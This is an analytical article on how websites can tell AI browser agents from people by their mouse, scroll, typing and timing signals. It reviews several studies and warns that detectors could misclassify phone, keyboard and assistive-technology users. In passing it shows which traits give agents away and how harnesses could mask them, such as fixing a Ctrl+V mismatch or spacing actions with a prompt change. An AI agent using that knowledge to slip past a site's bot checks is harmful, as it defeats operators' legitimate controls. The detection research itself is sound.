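The person leaves about 36 mousemove events (0.6 seconds × 60 per second) and the agent leaves one. A screen that refreshes 120 times a second could double the person's count, and a site that saves only some of the events would have fewer. Kang and colleagues' recorder keeps at most one mousemove every 16 milliseconds, which is close to the rate in the example.

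The person's pointer positions are about 11 pixels apart on average and perhaps 20 at top speed. At that spacing, the pointer would register on nearly every button or picture it crossed, although it might skip a thin line.

Clicks also differ in duration. The person holds the button down for 105 milliseconds, while the agent holds it for one. Choudhary and colleagues report that human clicks last around 100 to 120 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 30, and that their unmodified agent's clicks took less than 2.

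A cursor jump often doesn't show up as impossible speed, because the page can only compare the new position with the last one it received. If the agent's previous click was nine seconds earlier and 400 pixels away, the pointer appears to have moved at 44 pixels a second. The person averaged 667. A detector that looks for superhuman speed would pass the agent and might even flag the person. It needs to look for two distant positions with no events in between. On the first click after a page loads, there is no earlier position, so there is no jump to measure.

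### What the studies recorded

Wang and colleagues looked directly for cursor paths. They defined a movement as a run of mousemove events that ended in a click or in 250 milliseconds without any events. The students produced continuous streams of mousemove events. The seven agents produced pointer events only when they clicked, with one mousemove followed immediately by mousedown and mouseup in the same place.

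The cursor jump is therefore not specific to screenshot-driven agents. The seven agents included DOM-based and hybrid designs, and a DOM-based agent that picks a button from a list also has a place to click but no path for the cursor to follow. Because all seven showed the jump, it is little use for telling them apart, and the classifier had to rely on typing, scrolling and other features instead.

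The range of angles in a pointer path, which measures how much the path curves, was among the most important mouse features for recognizing people. Measuring a curve requires at least three points, and an agent's click supplies one. Wang and colleagues entered −1 where a feature couldn't be calculated, so the classifier may have learned only whether a path existed. That would be enough to distinguish these seven agents from people. The high ranking of curvature therefore doesn't show that the classifier could distinguish a human curve from an artificial one.

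Kang and colleagues reported mouse trajectories that seem to be the opposite of cursor jumps. On their sign-up pages, which had a text field with a button beside it, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each produced a trajectory of more than 150 pixels. Kang and colleagues interpreted this as actual movement from one click point to the next and linked it to the agents' use of screenshots. Skyvern had the shortest trajectories, and AutoGen's were also short on most pages.

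The length of a trajectory can't support that interpretation. It is normally the sum of the distances between successive recorded positions:

length = |p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + … + |pₙ − pₙ₋₁|

Suppose an agent clicks a text field and then jumps to a button 150 pixels away. The page records two cursor positions, which give a path length of 150 pixels. A person who moves the cursor between them in a straight line might leave 15 positions with the same path length. A slightly curved path would be a little longer, but the difference is far too small to show which visitor jumped.

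The other results also fit cursor jumps. A distance of 150 pixels is plausible between a text field and the button next to it. Skyvern submitted text without pressing any keys, so it probably set the field's value directly and didn't need to click the field. If it clicked only the button, the page recorded a single cursor position, which gives a path length of zero.

The results may still conflict, because the two teams tested different software. Kang and colleagues tested Claude through Anthropic's computer-use tool for developers, while Wang and colleagues used the Chrome extension, and one harness could add a cursor path where the other doesn't. The recorder's 16-millisecond limit could also hide a very quick path. If a harness sent ten positions within five milliseconds, the recorder might keep only one.

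The number of mousemove events before each click would show whether the cursor jumped (about one event) or moved along a path (dozens). Kang and colleagues don't report this number, but their recorder is public, so another team could use it to measure this. For now, a cursor jump is the much better supported explanation.

### How few measurements are enough

Choudhary and colleagues tested how many features a detector needs. They trained 9,401 classifiers, one for each combination of one to five features from a set of 17 numerical features. Each classified sessions as human, simulated bot or agent. The team counted a combination as perfect if its classifier caught every agent session in five test sets, four of which contained agents with disguised input.

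| Features in the combination | Combinations tested | Caught every agent | Best average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 136 | 4 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 680 | 51 | 0.974 |
| 4 | 2,380 | 309 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 6,188 | 1,168 | 0.991 |

The best F1 on each line may come from a combination that missed some agents. Path straightness was the only single feature that caught every agent, but it did so by flagging every visitor.

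Three features matter most for the useful combinations:

- mouse_event_rate is the number of mousemove events divided by the length of the session in seconds.
- click_duration_std is the standard deviation of the time between mousedown and mouseup, so it is near zero when every click takes equally long.
- teleport_click_ratio is the share of clicks that come within 100 milliseconds of a fast jump, which means a change of more than 100 pixels between mousemove events in less than 50 milliseconds.

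The best perfect pair, mouse_event_rate with teleport_click_ratio, had an average F1 of 0.926, and 99.4% of its agent flags were correct. A separate procedure, described below, selected mouse_event_rate with click_duration_std, which had an average F1 of 0.904, and all of its agent flags were correct. The averages are lower than the agent results because the classifiers still confused some people with simulated bots. Using five features raised the average F1 to 0.991, and using all 17 raised it to 0.995.

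The values of teleport_click_ratio are the reverse of what its name suggests. All 1,025 agent sessions scored exactly zero, while people clustered around 0.05. Judging from the two logs above, this is probably because an agent's previous mousemove is usually seconds old, so its jump isn't fast by this definition, whereas a person flicking the mouse can easily cover 100 pixels in 50 milliseconds. The feature detects agents by their lack of quick human movements. An appendix to the study still gives an older definition with no time limit, which divides the number of jumps over 100 pixels by the number of clicks and caps the result at 1. A developer who copied that version would get high scores for many agents instead of zeros.

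Choudhary and colleagues found the second pair by starting with all 17 features and removing them one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss did the least harm. They could remove 15 without the classifier missing an agent. Several measures of the path's shape were removed early, and the four features designed to capture a model's cycle of pausing, thinking and acting were all gone by the tenth removal. With only mouse_event_rate left, detection of undisguised agents fell to 70%, because some people also move the mouse very little.

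Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the automation interface rather than the model's reasoning. This is probably right for telling agents from people, but the feature removals are weaker evidence for it than they seem. When two features carry the same information, the procedure discards one of them, so a discarded feature may still be informative. Better evidence is that the classifiers still caught every session when the team planned all the agent's actions in advance, which removed the model's pauses. The model does affect timing, since Lugoloobi and colleagues used timing to identify models running in the same harness, but detecting an agent doesn't require it.

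It's unclear how literally to take the phrase "two features". Choudhary and colleagues write in one passage that they excluded seven yes-or-no flags from the search, and in another that every combination included them. One flag records whether the visitor used the keyboard at all, which the human CAPTCHA solvers never did, so it could have done much to distinguish them from agents. The single-feature classifier failed, which suggests that the team left the flags out, because the classifier should have done better with them.

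Some of the difference in mouse_event_rate may also come from the recording method. At least some of the human recordings in the CAPTCHA dataset stored the pointer's position at regular intervals, 240 times a second by default, and the team converted those positions into events. The agent recordings contain the events the browser sent. The gap between one mousemove and several dozen is too large to come only from the recording method, but the exact rates shouldn't be used as thresholds on a real site.

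The evidence on missing wheel events is much weaker. Choudhary and colleagues found no wheel data in any of the 1,025 agent sessions and treat this as part of the signature. But their list of recorded event types includes scroll and not wheel, so the recorder may not have been set up to capture wheel events. The human comparison doesn't help, because nobody scrolls while solving a CAPTCHA with the mouse. Some agents should also produce wheel events. OpenAI's Linux sample scrolls by pressing the virtual mouse buttons that Linux uses for a wheel, and the browser would normally report those presses as wheel events.

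Choudhary and colleagues expect the same signature from anything that uses CDP, including Puppeteer and extensions with the debugger permission, but they tested only Playwright. Wang and colleagues' results support this expectation for the cursor jump. Skyvern uses Playwright, Browser Use has its own CDP interface, and Claude's extension uses the debugger permission, yet all three produced a single mousemove before each click.

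Detection is less certain for agents that use operating-system input, which the study left out. Choudhary and colleagues expect such agents to evade their detector, but this may be too pessimistic, at least for an unmodified agent. The cursor jumps because the harness sends a destination without a path, and the Linux sample does that too. An agent using that sample should produce very few mousemove events, like one using Playwright, although its clicks may differ in length. None of these studies tested the same agent with both input methods.

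### People who click without a path

A missing pointer path suggests an agent only if the visitor is using a mouse or trackpad, and a large share of visitors aren't.

Touchscreens are the most common case. A finger doesn't travel across the page before it taps, so there is no path to record. To keep older sites working, browsers follow a tap with imitation mousemove, mousedown, mouseup and click events at the same point. Wang and colleagues found the same sequence in all seven agents. The browser normally sends these events together after the finger lifts, so the time between mousedown and mouseup is tiny however long the finger was down. A phone user would therefore have a low mouse_event_rate and a click_duration_std near zero. A detector that used only these two features would probably label many phone users as agents.

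This problem is fairly easy to fix, because a real tap also produces touchstart and touchend events, and browsers report whether a pointer event came from a mouse, a pen or a finger. A site can check each event and apply the mouse rules only to mouse input. Checking whether the device supports touch wouldn't be enough, because Wang and colleagues found that Manus's cloud browser reported support for ten simultaneous touch points.

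Some people navigate by keyboard because it's quicker or because they can't use a mouse. They press Tab to reach a button and Enter or the space bar to activate it. The page gets a trusted click with no mousemove, mousedown or mouseup, which looks more like a page script's click() than an agent's click at coordinates. The key presses just before the click usually show that it came from the keyboard.

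Assistive technology is harder to allow for, because there may be no key presses either. A screen reader can activate a button on a web page through the operating system's accessibility interface. With voice control, a person can say the name of a button or pick a spot from a numbered grid on the screen, and the software clicks it. Like an agent's harness, that software starts from a destination, so the pointer can jump. Eye and head trackers may leave a continuous path, a shaky one or a series of jumps, depending on the device and its settings. Agents and assistive software can also send input to the browser by the same route, since Choudhary and colleagues list the macOS Accessibility API among the ways agents send input.

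A remote desktop can make a person's smooth cursor movement reach the page as a few widely spaced points, or in the worst case as one. The program on the person's own computer sends pointer positions over the network to the machine where the browser runs, and on a slow connection it may merge or drop some of them. That machine may also be in a data center, like a cloud agent's, so an office worker on a virtual desktop could look suspicious in both the pointer data and the network address.

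Even people using an ordinary mouse sometimes click without the page recording any pointer movement first. The pointer may already be in the right place when a new page loads, as when someone clicks "Next" repeatedly. If a page contains a map or video from another site, that site receives the mouse events inside it, so the pointer can appear to jump from one side of the map or video to the other in the outer page's record.

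A low event rate is even more common. Someone who reads for a minute and then makes the single movement in the example produces 36 mousemove events, or about 0.6 per second. Choudhary and colleagues expect a person to produce 10 to 50 per second.

The controlled studies provide almost no information on how often these visitors would set off a false alarm. Before flagging a visitor, a cautious site could wait for several clicks that are far apart on the page, that the browser reports as coming from a mouse, and that have no cursor movement leading to them. This would avoid flagging most people on phones and most who navigate by keyboard. It might still flag people who use voice control, because their software can meet all these conditions, so a site that blocked visitors for cursor jumps alone would probably lock out some disabled people.

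## Scrolling and text entry

All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested moved the pointer in jumps, so pointer data couldn't be used to distinguish the agents. Their scrolling and text entry varied much more. Some worked down a page in steps, while others jumped straight to the element they needed. Some pasted their text, some filled in fields without pressing a key, and Browser Use typed about 65 characters a second.

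### Why some agents have to scroll

An agent that works only from screenshots can't click a button until a screenshot shows it. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the screenshot-driven agents had a viewport of 1280 by 768 pixels. That shows less than a fifth of a page 4,000 pixels tall, so an agent would need at least five scrolls to see all of it. The agent needs a new screenshot after each scroll, so the page records gaps between scrolls.

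An agent that reads the page's code can often find an element without scrolling. The DOM or accessibility tree may include elements below the visible area, and Kang and colleagues point out that the model can then consider a button there before scrolling to it. When the agent clicks the button, its automation library can scroll the button into view at once, and the page records one large jump.

Scroll depth also limits how much of a page a screenshot-driven agent can have read. If the agent never scrolls past the first third of an article, the model hasn't seen the ending. Scroll depth would be a poor measure of how much a DOM-based agent had read. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the deepest point their agents reached on each page, how far down they were when they left, and how often they reversed direction.

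### Instant jumps and short bursts

Wang and colleagues measured the distance and duration of each scroll burst, a short run of scrolling. All seven agents moved the page in separate jumps, whereas a person's mouse wheel or trackpad usually produces a series of small changes.

Skyvern and Manus showed the clearest instant jumps. Many of their scrolls lasted 0 milliseconds, presumably because a jump produces a single scroll event. Their scroll distances also clustered around particular values, as they did for Browser Use. A button is at the same height each time the page loads, so an agent that jumps to it scrolls the same distance on every visit.

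Wang and colleagues attribute Skyvern's clusters to Playwright, which can scroll an element into view instantly, and suspect that Manus and Browser Use do something similar. But the clusters emerged over hundreds of visits to identical pages, so a single visit to a site would show the jump but not the cluster.

Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude's Chrome extension and Comet scrolled in several short bursts, which fits an agent that looks at part of a page, moves down and looks again. Browser Use did this in addition to its jumps.

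Five of these seven agents explored pages by scrolling in steps, contrary to the common claim that agents don't. ChatGPT Agent, which navigated using screenshots, exceeded the students' averages for scroll distance and duration. The effect size was 0.35, meaning a randomly chosen ChatGPT Agent measurement would be higher than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three. These averages seem to describe individual bursts of scrolling, so they don't show that the agent covered more of the page in total.

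The students scrolled longer and further than the other agents. On the same scale, their durations were higher in about five of six comparisons and their distances in about seven of ten. Their durations also varied more than any agent's, and their distances varied more than those of most agents, but not those of Manus, Skyvern or ChatGPT Agent. Because the distances overlap this much, a simple limit on scroll distance would misclassify many visits.

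An agent's scroll pattern depends on how the harness carries out actions as well as on how the model receives the page. For example, an agent can find a button in a screenshot and still click it through a library that scrolls to the element automatically. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct jumps point to an agent that reads the DOM and that bursts point to one that uses vision, which is plausible as a tendency but a poor test. Kang and colleagues class Skyvern as primarily vision-based, yet it was one of the two agents that jumped most clearly, and Claude's extension can read a page's text but scrolled in bursts.

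People cause instant jumps too. Pressing Tab to reach a field below the visible area makes the browser scroll there at once. A link to a later section, a "Back to top" button or the browser's search function can do the same. A single jump is therefore weak evidence of an agent, even if no wheel event precedes it.

### Three ways to fill in a field

An agent can enter "penguin" in a search box by pasting the word, setting the field's value directly or pressing seven keys, and the page receives different events in each case.

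| Method | Events for "penguin" | Agents that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Paste with a keyboard shortcut | keydown and keyup for Ctrl and V, one paste, one "input" | ChatGPT Agent |
| Paste without a shortcut | One paste, normally one "input" | Atlas, Comet |
| Direct value | No key events; "input" or change only if the software sends them | Claude's extension; Skyvern for part of a long text |
| Keystrokes | Seven each of keydown, "input" and keyup | Browser Use, Manus, Skyvern; Claude's extension when told to type |

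According to *Element*, MDN's page on the "input" event, setting a field's value from a program doesn't fire that event. Many sites run code when a field changes, for example to enable a "Next" button, so software that sets a value often has to send an event as well.

Setting a field's value directly takes more than mouse and keyboard input, so it suggests that at least the harness can access the page's elements.

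Automation libraries often favor direct entry because it's quick and reliable. Playwright advises developers to use its fill function most of the time, and to type character by character only if the page has special keyboard handling. Playwright's *Forms*, which documents its tools for agents, describes a text-entry command that enters the whole text at once unless the "slowly" option is set. Skyvern's documentation recommends typing for fields that respond to individual key presses, such as search boxes with suggestions and fields for one-time codes. One agent may therefore use both methods in the same form.

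### Pasting, typing and switching between them

ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, but only ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V. The operating system it reported alternated between Linux and Mac, and it used Ctrl+V on both. Macs normally paste with Cmd+V, so a successful paste straight after Ctrl+V suggests that a reported Mac is wrong. A site can check for this without training a classifier or choosing a time limit, but a developer could easily fix the mismatch.

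On a Mac, Atlas and Comet appeared to fire a paste event from software, without a keyboard shortcut. A paste event created by a script doesn't change the document's contents, according to Microsoft's *Element*, a reference page on the paste event. The agents must therefore have inserted the text separately or had the browser perform a real paste. A real paste is plausible because both products are browsers. The isTrusted property would help distinguish the two cases. On Windows, Comet also pressed Ctrl+A before pasting, probably to select and replace any text already in the field.

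Claude's extension normally set values directly and produced only a "change" event. When a person edits a text field, "input" events come before the "change" event, so a "change" event alone is a strong sign of software, though not necessarily of an AI agent.

The forum task included an instruction to type the reply rather than paste it. Only Claude's extension changed its method in response, switching from direct entry to keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet never typed text, even with this instruction. A user's prompt can therefore change an agent's signature, but only if the harness offers another method and the model chooses it.

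For text longer than 20 characters, Skyvern's code sets all but the last 20 characters directly, then types the rest. A 700-character forum reply would arrive with only 20 key presses. This is probably meant to save time while still triggering any code on the page that responds to typing. A site could detect it by comparing the length of the text with the number of key presses, although someone who pastes a paragraph and then adds a few words would look similar.

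Kang and colleagues got different results for agents with the same names. Their Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents each produced about 40 to 70 keydown events per session. Three pages asked for an email address, so that is roughly 13 to 23 key presses per address, about enough to type each one in full. AutoGen produced almost no keydown events, and Skyvern produced none.

Some of these differences arise because the two teams tested Claude through different harnesses, and only the Chrome extension has access to the page's elements. The ChatGPT and Skyvern results probably differ because of versions or settings. A rule such as "ChatGPT pastes" may apply to only one version of one product.

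Whether a paste event occurred was the most important of the 50 behavioral features in the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on all their data. This feature cleanly divided the seven agents into those that pasted and those that didn't. It helps identify an agent, but using it to tell agents from people would be risky, because people often paste too.

### Typing speed and rhythm

When an agent does press keys, two intervals describe its typing. *TypeNet* (2020), a paper on recognizing people by the way they type, defines hold latency as the time from pressing a key to releasing it, and inter-key latency as the time from releasing one key to pressing the next. Wang and colleagues took the same two measures from a later TypeNet paper. The speeds in the last column are based on the sum of the two, which is the time from one key press to the next.

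| Visitor | Average time between keys (ms) | Standard deviation | Average hold (ms) | Standard deviation | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's extension, told to type | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 667 |
| Manus | 1.39 | 0.21 | 52.92 | 0.53 | 18 |
| Browser Use | 5.31 | 0.19 | 10.19 | 0.90 | 65 |
| Skyvern | 9.52 | 0.81 | 11.33 | 0.56 | 48 |
| Comet, shortcuts only | – | – | 2.97 | 1.66 | – |
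| ChatGPT Agent, shortcuts only | – | – | 66.58 | 34.46 | – |
| People | 120.43 | 78.74 | 97.48 | 27.13 | 4.6 |

The students typed about 55 words a minute. At that speed, a 700-character reply would take roughly two and a half minutes, not counting pauses to think, while Claude's extension would type it in about a second. Practically every student's average time between keystrokes was longer than every agent's (effect size 1.00).

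Manus held each key for about 53 milliseconds, which a quick human typist could plausibly match. But its hold times were more uniform than any person's, with a standard deviation of about half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for the students.

However, a detector that looked only for unusually regular hold times would miss ChatGPT Agent. Its hold times had a standard deviation of 34.46 milliseconds, higher than the students' 27.13. These figures, from the appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper, don't support their claim that human hold times varied more than any agent's. Pasting with Ctrl+V produces uneven hold times because Ctrl goes down before V and comes up after it, so Ctrl is always held much longer.

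The order of key events is another clue. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, so the page receives two keydowns followed by two keyups. Wang and colleagues often saw this among the students. Playwright's reference page for keyboard input, *class keyboard*, describes a typing function that sends a keydown, an "input" event and a keyup for each character in turn, so keystrokes don't overlap. None of the 50 features measured this overlap directly, so a detector that did might perform better, at least until harnesses began to imitate it.

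### Browser Use: 18 milliseconds in the code, 5 on the page

Browser Use's code is public, so Wang and colleagues could compare its programmed rhythm with the rhythm a website recorded. Browser Use said in a blog post that it replaced Playwright with its own CDP interface partly because Playwright's server delayed the thousands of calls the agent makes to check details such as the position and opacity of elements.

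For each character, the code sends a key press, waits 1 millisecond, sends the release, and waits 18 milliseconds before the next press. The page should therefore record a hold of about 1 millisecond and a gap of about 18 milliseconds, but it recorded a hold of 10.19 milliseconds and a gap of 5.31 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues think the difference probably arises in the renderer, the part of the browser that processes the page. After a key press, the renderer updates the text and redraws the field. If the key release arrives during this work, it waits in a queue, so the key appears to stay down longer. Events that arrived 18 milliseconds apart can then reach the page closer together.

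This accounts for most of the difference, but perhaps not all. The programmed cycle lasts 19 milliseconds per character. If the renderer stretches the hold to 10.19 milliseconds, about 8.8 should remain before the next key, but the measured gap was 5.31. A queue can delay events, but it can't make a long text arrive faster than the harness sends it. In a short field, a delay to the first key could explain the smaller gap, because the remaining keys would arrive closer together. The test may also have used a different code path from the one with the 18-millisecond wait.

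Browser Use ran on several operating systems, so its average of 5.31 milliseconds may also combine speeds that varied considerably between computers. The margin of error suggests that session averages differed by about 5 milliseconds, although the rhythm within each session was very steady. A detector tuned to either 5 or 18 milliseconds could miss Browser Use on some machines, but a much looser limit would still separate it from people.

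### Deleting and refilling

Delete made up 7% of key presses for Manus and 2% for Skyvern, even though agents don't hit wrong keys by accident. Wang and colleagues found comparable rates of Backspace and Delete among the students, and the share of deletions contributed nothing to their classifier.

Manus pressed Delete before it began filling in a field, apparently to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted all of it and typed something with the same meaning. Wang and colleagues suggest that it was trying several versions written by the model. Deletions made up only 2% of its key presses, so it can't have been deleting one letter at a time. It probably selected the text and removed it all at once. A person correcting a typo would more often type most of a word, delete a letter or two and continue.

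When Browser Use clears a field, its code sends an extra "input" event and an extra "change" event before it enters any text. On the flight-booking form, it produced about twice as many change events as the other agents. Change events help identify Browser Use, but they don't separate people from agents in general, because the task largely determines how many fields a visitor has to change.

Kang and colleagues also found that Browser Use's number of key presses varied widely between sessions. They suggest that it sometimes had to redo a field it had filled in incorrectly, because it refers to page elements by numbers that can go out of date when the page changes. A screenshot-driven agent doesn't use element numbers, though it can misjudge an element's position.

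### People who fill in forms without typing

A site that expects a keystroke for each character could mistake a customer for an agent, because people often fill in fields without typing. A password manager can insert a username and password instantly, and the browser's autofill can complete a whole address form. A dictated sentence may appear in one piece. People also paste discount codes, tracking numbers and long replies they wrote elsewhere.

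Form events don't always show whether an agent filled in a form. According to MDN, autofill should fire an "input" event, which would distinguish it from the change-only entry that Claude's extension used. But a password manager that sets values with a script may leave almost the same record as an agent that does so. The browser can also restore an earlier form when someone presses the Back button without firing any "input" events, which leaves the site with a completed form and no record of anyone filling it in.

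Phones cause similar problems because swipe typing and predictive text can enter a whole word at once, and the keydown events may not identify the letters. People who write Chinese or Japanese often type a phonetic spelling and then choose the characters, so the number of key presses doesn't match the length of the text.

Even very fast keystrokes can come from a person's devices or software rather than an agent. Many barcode scanners send their data as keystrokes, and some security keys type a one-time password when the user touches them. Text expanders, which replace an abbreviation with a stored phrase, can produce a similar burst in the middle of ordinary typing.

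The students used their own browsers, so some may have autofilled the traveler details, but Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for those students. A student who autofilled an entire form would have no key timings, so the classifier could get the same values for those features as it did for Atlas.

A site could reduce these mistakes by treating a field without key presses as no evidence either way. A long original reply that arrives one character at a time, with only a few milliseconds between keys, is much harder to explain as human typing. But a detector that used only that signal would miss every agent that pastes its text.

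## Pauses between actions and the screenshot cycle

An agent can type a whole sentence in a fraction of a second and then do nothing for ten seconds. Most of that pause is usually inference latency, because the model must process a new screenshot before returning another action. A site can measure the pause precisely but can't determine its cause, and people often pause for just as long.

### What fills the gap

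If the model returns one action at a time, the inter-action gap has five parts:

gap = execution + waiting for the page + capture + transfer + inference

Capture and transfer refer to the screenshot. *SpecGUI* (2026), a paper on making such agents faster, splits inference into encoding the image, reading the prompt and earlier steps (prefill), and generating the answer piece by piece (decoding). Many models write out their reasoning before choosing an action, which lengthens decoding. An agent may therefore pause for less time before clicking an obvious "Continue" button than before choosing between three similar flights.

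Inference took up most of the time in two recent measurements of screenshot-driven agents. *PastForward* (2026) timed an agent whose model ran on the phone itself. The average step took 11.1 seconds, made up of 2.6 for prefill, 6.0 for decoding and 2.5 between the action and the next screen. *UI-Mate* (2026) reports a median step of 3.0 seconds for a desktop agent, including 2.1 for the model call.

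The harness often waits a fixed time for the page. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that two environments for testing computer-use agents, OSWorld and Gym-Anything, both sleep for two seconds after every action. In Gym-Anything, capturing the screen took about another 0.3 seconds and transferring the image about 0.2. The paper shows that these delays are avoidable by describing a faster set-up in which input took 2 to 27 milliseconds and capture about one, so inference accounted for nearly all of the pause between actions.

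A fixed wait before each screenshot can be too short or too long. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls a screenshot premature if the harness captures it while the screen is still changing, and counts any time between the last change and the screenshot as idle. A premature screenshot can lead the model to click something that isn't ready, so the site may record a click with no effect and then a second attempt. A longer wait avoids this but adds idle time to every pause between actions.

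### One action per call, then three

The values in this example are illustrative.

| Part of the gap | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Execution | 0.1 |
| Waiting for the page | 1.0 |
| Capture | 0.3 |
| Transfer | 0.2 |
| Inference | 3.4 |
| **Total** | **5.0** |

Suppose an agent fills in a short form with six actions. In the first case, the model returns one action per call. In the second, it returns three actions per call, and the harness runs them without pausing in between. The table shows each action's start time in seconds.

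| Action | One per call | Three per call |
|---|---|---|
| Click the name field | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Type the name | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Click the email field | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Type the address | 15.0 | 5.2 |
| Tick a box | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| Click "Submit" | 25.0 | 5.4 |

With one action per call, all five gaps last 5.0 seconds. With three actions per call, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 5.0, 0.1 and 0.1 seconds. A chart of gaps from many such visits would have two peaks, one for gaps inside bursts and one for gaps between them. The three-action agent also leaves one long pause instead of five, so the site has less to measure.

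The coefficient of variation describes how regular the gaps are:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

The coefficient of variation of the gaps between actions is their standard deviation divided by their average. It is zero if every gap is the same length, around 1 if actions occur at random at a steady average rate, and above 1 if they come in bursts. Dividing by the average allows comparison between fast and slow agents.

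In the first case the coefficient is zero. Real inference times vary, so gaps of 4.6, 5.3, 4.9, 5.4 and 4.8 seconds would be more realistic. These gaps are still very regular, with a coefficient of 0.06. In the second case the average gap is 1.08 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.96, so the coefficient is 1.8.

One unusual pause can change the result substantially. If the first agent also waits 60 seconds for its user to approve a purchase, its coefficient rises from zero to 1.4, which makes a very steady agent look bursty. A site would do better to look at the individual gaps as well, at least if the visit has more than a handful.

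### Screenshots follow actions, not a clock

According to the three largest providers' documentation, the harness captures the screen after the actions finish. If it instead took screenshots at a fixed interval, such as every two seconds, the agent's actions might line up with that interval.

- OpenAI tells developers to execute the permitted actions in order and then capture the updated screen. With code execution, the model's program should check the screen after a short group of actions.
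- Anthropic makes the screenshot one of the commands Claude can request. Claude typically puts it at the end of a batch, and if it doesn't, the harness can attach one anyway.
- Google has the harness take a new screenshot once the action has finished and return it with the result.

As early as January 2025, OpenAI described the model behind Operator as repeating a loop of perception, reasoning and action, with no mention of a timer.

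*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) mentions an experimental exception to the screenshot cycle, a research interface that samples the screen continuously and filters the frames for changes. The paper notes that this kind of work improves what the agent sees but not how quickly it can act. A site would still receive actions at the model's pace.

A harness with a fixed sleep can make the timing of actions look regular. If it sleeps for two seconds after every action, no two actions can be less than two seconds apart, however fast the model is. Gaps still vary above that minimum because inference time varies. A long visit with many actions and no gap under two seconds would be quite odd for a person, so the shortest gaps may be more informative than the average.

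All three providers now let a model return several actions at once, but none requires it. Anthropic has a setting that limits Claude to one action per turn, for harnesses that can't run more. Anthropic also suggests a prompt that asks Claude to take a screenshot and check the result after each step, which should have a similar effect. A developer could therefore turn bursts of actions into evenly spaced single actions by changing one sentence in the prompt.

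The spacing inside a burst also depends on the harness. Google's sample code waits for the page to load and then sleeps for one second after every action, even when the model has returned several. In the example above, the short gaps would grow from 0.1 to 1.1 seconds, and the coefficient of variation would fall from 1.8 to 0.8. With OpenAI's code execution, the spacing depends on the program the model writes. PyAutoGUI, for instance, pauses for 0.1 seconds after each call by default. A loop that clicks "Next" ten times would look much like an ordinary script while it runs.

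A single action from the model can produce a burst. Google's sample turns one typing command with coordinates into a click, a select-all shortcut, a Backspace press and the text itself, followed by Enter if the command specifies it.

### What a site has to infer

The site has the times of clicks, key presses and scrolls, and of the browser's requests for pages and images. It can't use these to divide the gap between actions into its five parts. A nine-second pause could come from a slow model, a fast model with a slow harness, or two model calls in a row.

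Two calls happen in a row whenever the model looks again without acting. Suppose the agent in the example receives a screenshot, can't read the small print and asks to zoom in. The harness captures and transfers another image, the model runs again, and the gap grows from 5.0 to 8.9 seconds. Over several visits, the distribution of this agent's gaps might have one peak at 5 seconds and a smaller one at 9, although the model's speed hasn't changed.

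The wait for the page also varies with the action. *MyAG* (2026) measured how long a web agent's actions took to carry out, excluding the time the model spent choosing them. Clicks averaged 3.7 seconds, typing 2.6 and scrolls 1.0. Clicks probably take longest because many load a new page. An agent scrolling through a long article would therefore leave shorter gaps between actions than the same agent working through a checkout, even if the model took equally long over every decision.

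A site knows how quickly it sent the page, so it can subtract the load time from the gap between actions to get a somewhat better estimate of the remaining delay. But that delay would still combine inference time with any sleeps the developer added and any time the user spent approving a step.

### Measured rhythms

Kang and colleagues recorded two kinds of interval in their comparison of agents, crawlers and people. Inter-request intervals are the times between the requests that reach the server, and inter-event intervals are the times between events in the browser. The rhythms differed noticeably, and a classifier using only request timing could often recognize the agent:

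| Agent | Main way of reading the page | Rhythm | F1, request timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Screenshots | Fast, and consistent between runs | 0.903 |
| Gemini | Screenshots | Slow, with even intervals | 0.900 |
| ChatGPT | Screenshots | Bursts separated by long pauses | 0.949 |
| Browser Use | DOM | Fast within a run, but speed differed between runs | 0.750 |
| AutoGen | Accessibility tree | Longest intervals between events | 0.716 |

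Three screenshot-driven agents each had a different rhythm, so the design has no single timing signature. The classifier did best on ChatGPT, whose timing was the least regular of the three. Irregular timing can be distinctive if it varies in a consistent way.

Seven of ChatGPT's 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the others. Kang and colleagues suggest that the agent was waiting for confirmation or reasoning at length. Waiting for confirmation seems less likely, since they wrote the prompt to keep agents from stopping to ask the user questions. The similar lengths of the seven runs might also point to a timeout somewhere in the system, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

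The event intervals are harder to interpret than the request intervals. ChatGPT's were short on average, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that it acts quickly once it starts. But ChatGPT pressed dozens of keys per session, and each key press adds very short intervals that lower the average. Kang and colleagues attribute AutoGen's long intervals to calling the model for each action, but AutoGen pressed almost no keys, and an agent that enters text without keystrokes would have longer intervals anyway. Counting each run of typing as one action would give a better comparison of how long the models take.

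Their coefficient of variation also differs from the one in the example. They calculated it from the request rates of all 30 runs of an agent, so it describes how consistent the agent is between runs. An agent could send requests in bursts in every run and still score low. They left the coefficient out of the classifier because calculating it from all the runs would have leaked information about the test data.

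Kang and colleagues used the November 2025 version of Anthropic's tool, so their Claude result may already be out of date for developers who have upgraded. Anthropic tells developers upgrading to the current version to run every action in a response instead of reading only the first. A harness with this change could switch from single actions to bursts even if the model stays the same.

In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded people and agents using 21 mobile apps. UI-TARS, a screenshot-driven agent, mostly left 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and Mobile-Agent-E left as much as 50 to 80 seconds. The distribution of people's intervals peaked near zero and had a long tail.

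In Zhu and colleagues' results for social media apps, a simple rule based on intervals was right 88% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a rule based on how long each tap lasted. This is weaker support than their claim that the agents' delays are sufficient for reliable detection would suggest. The slowest figures also come from an agent running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024.

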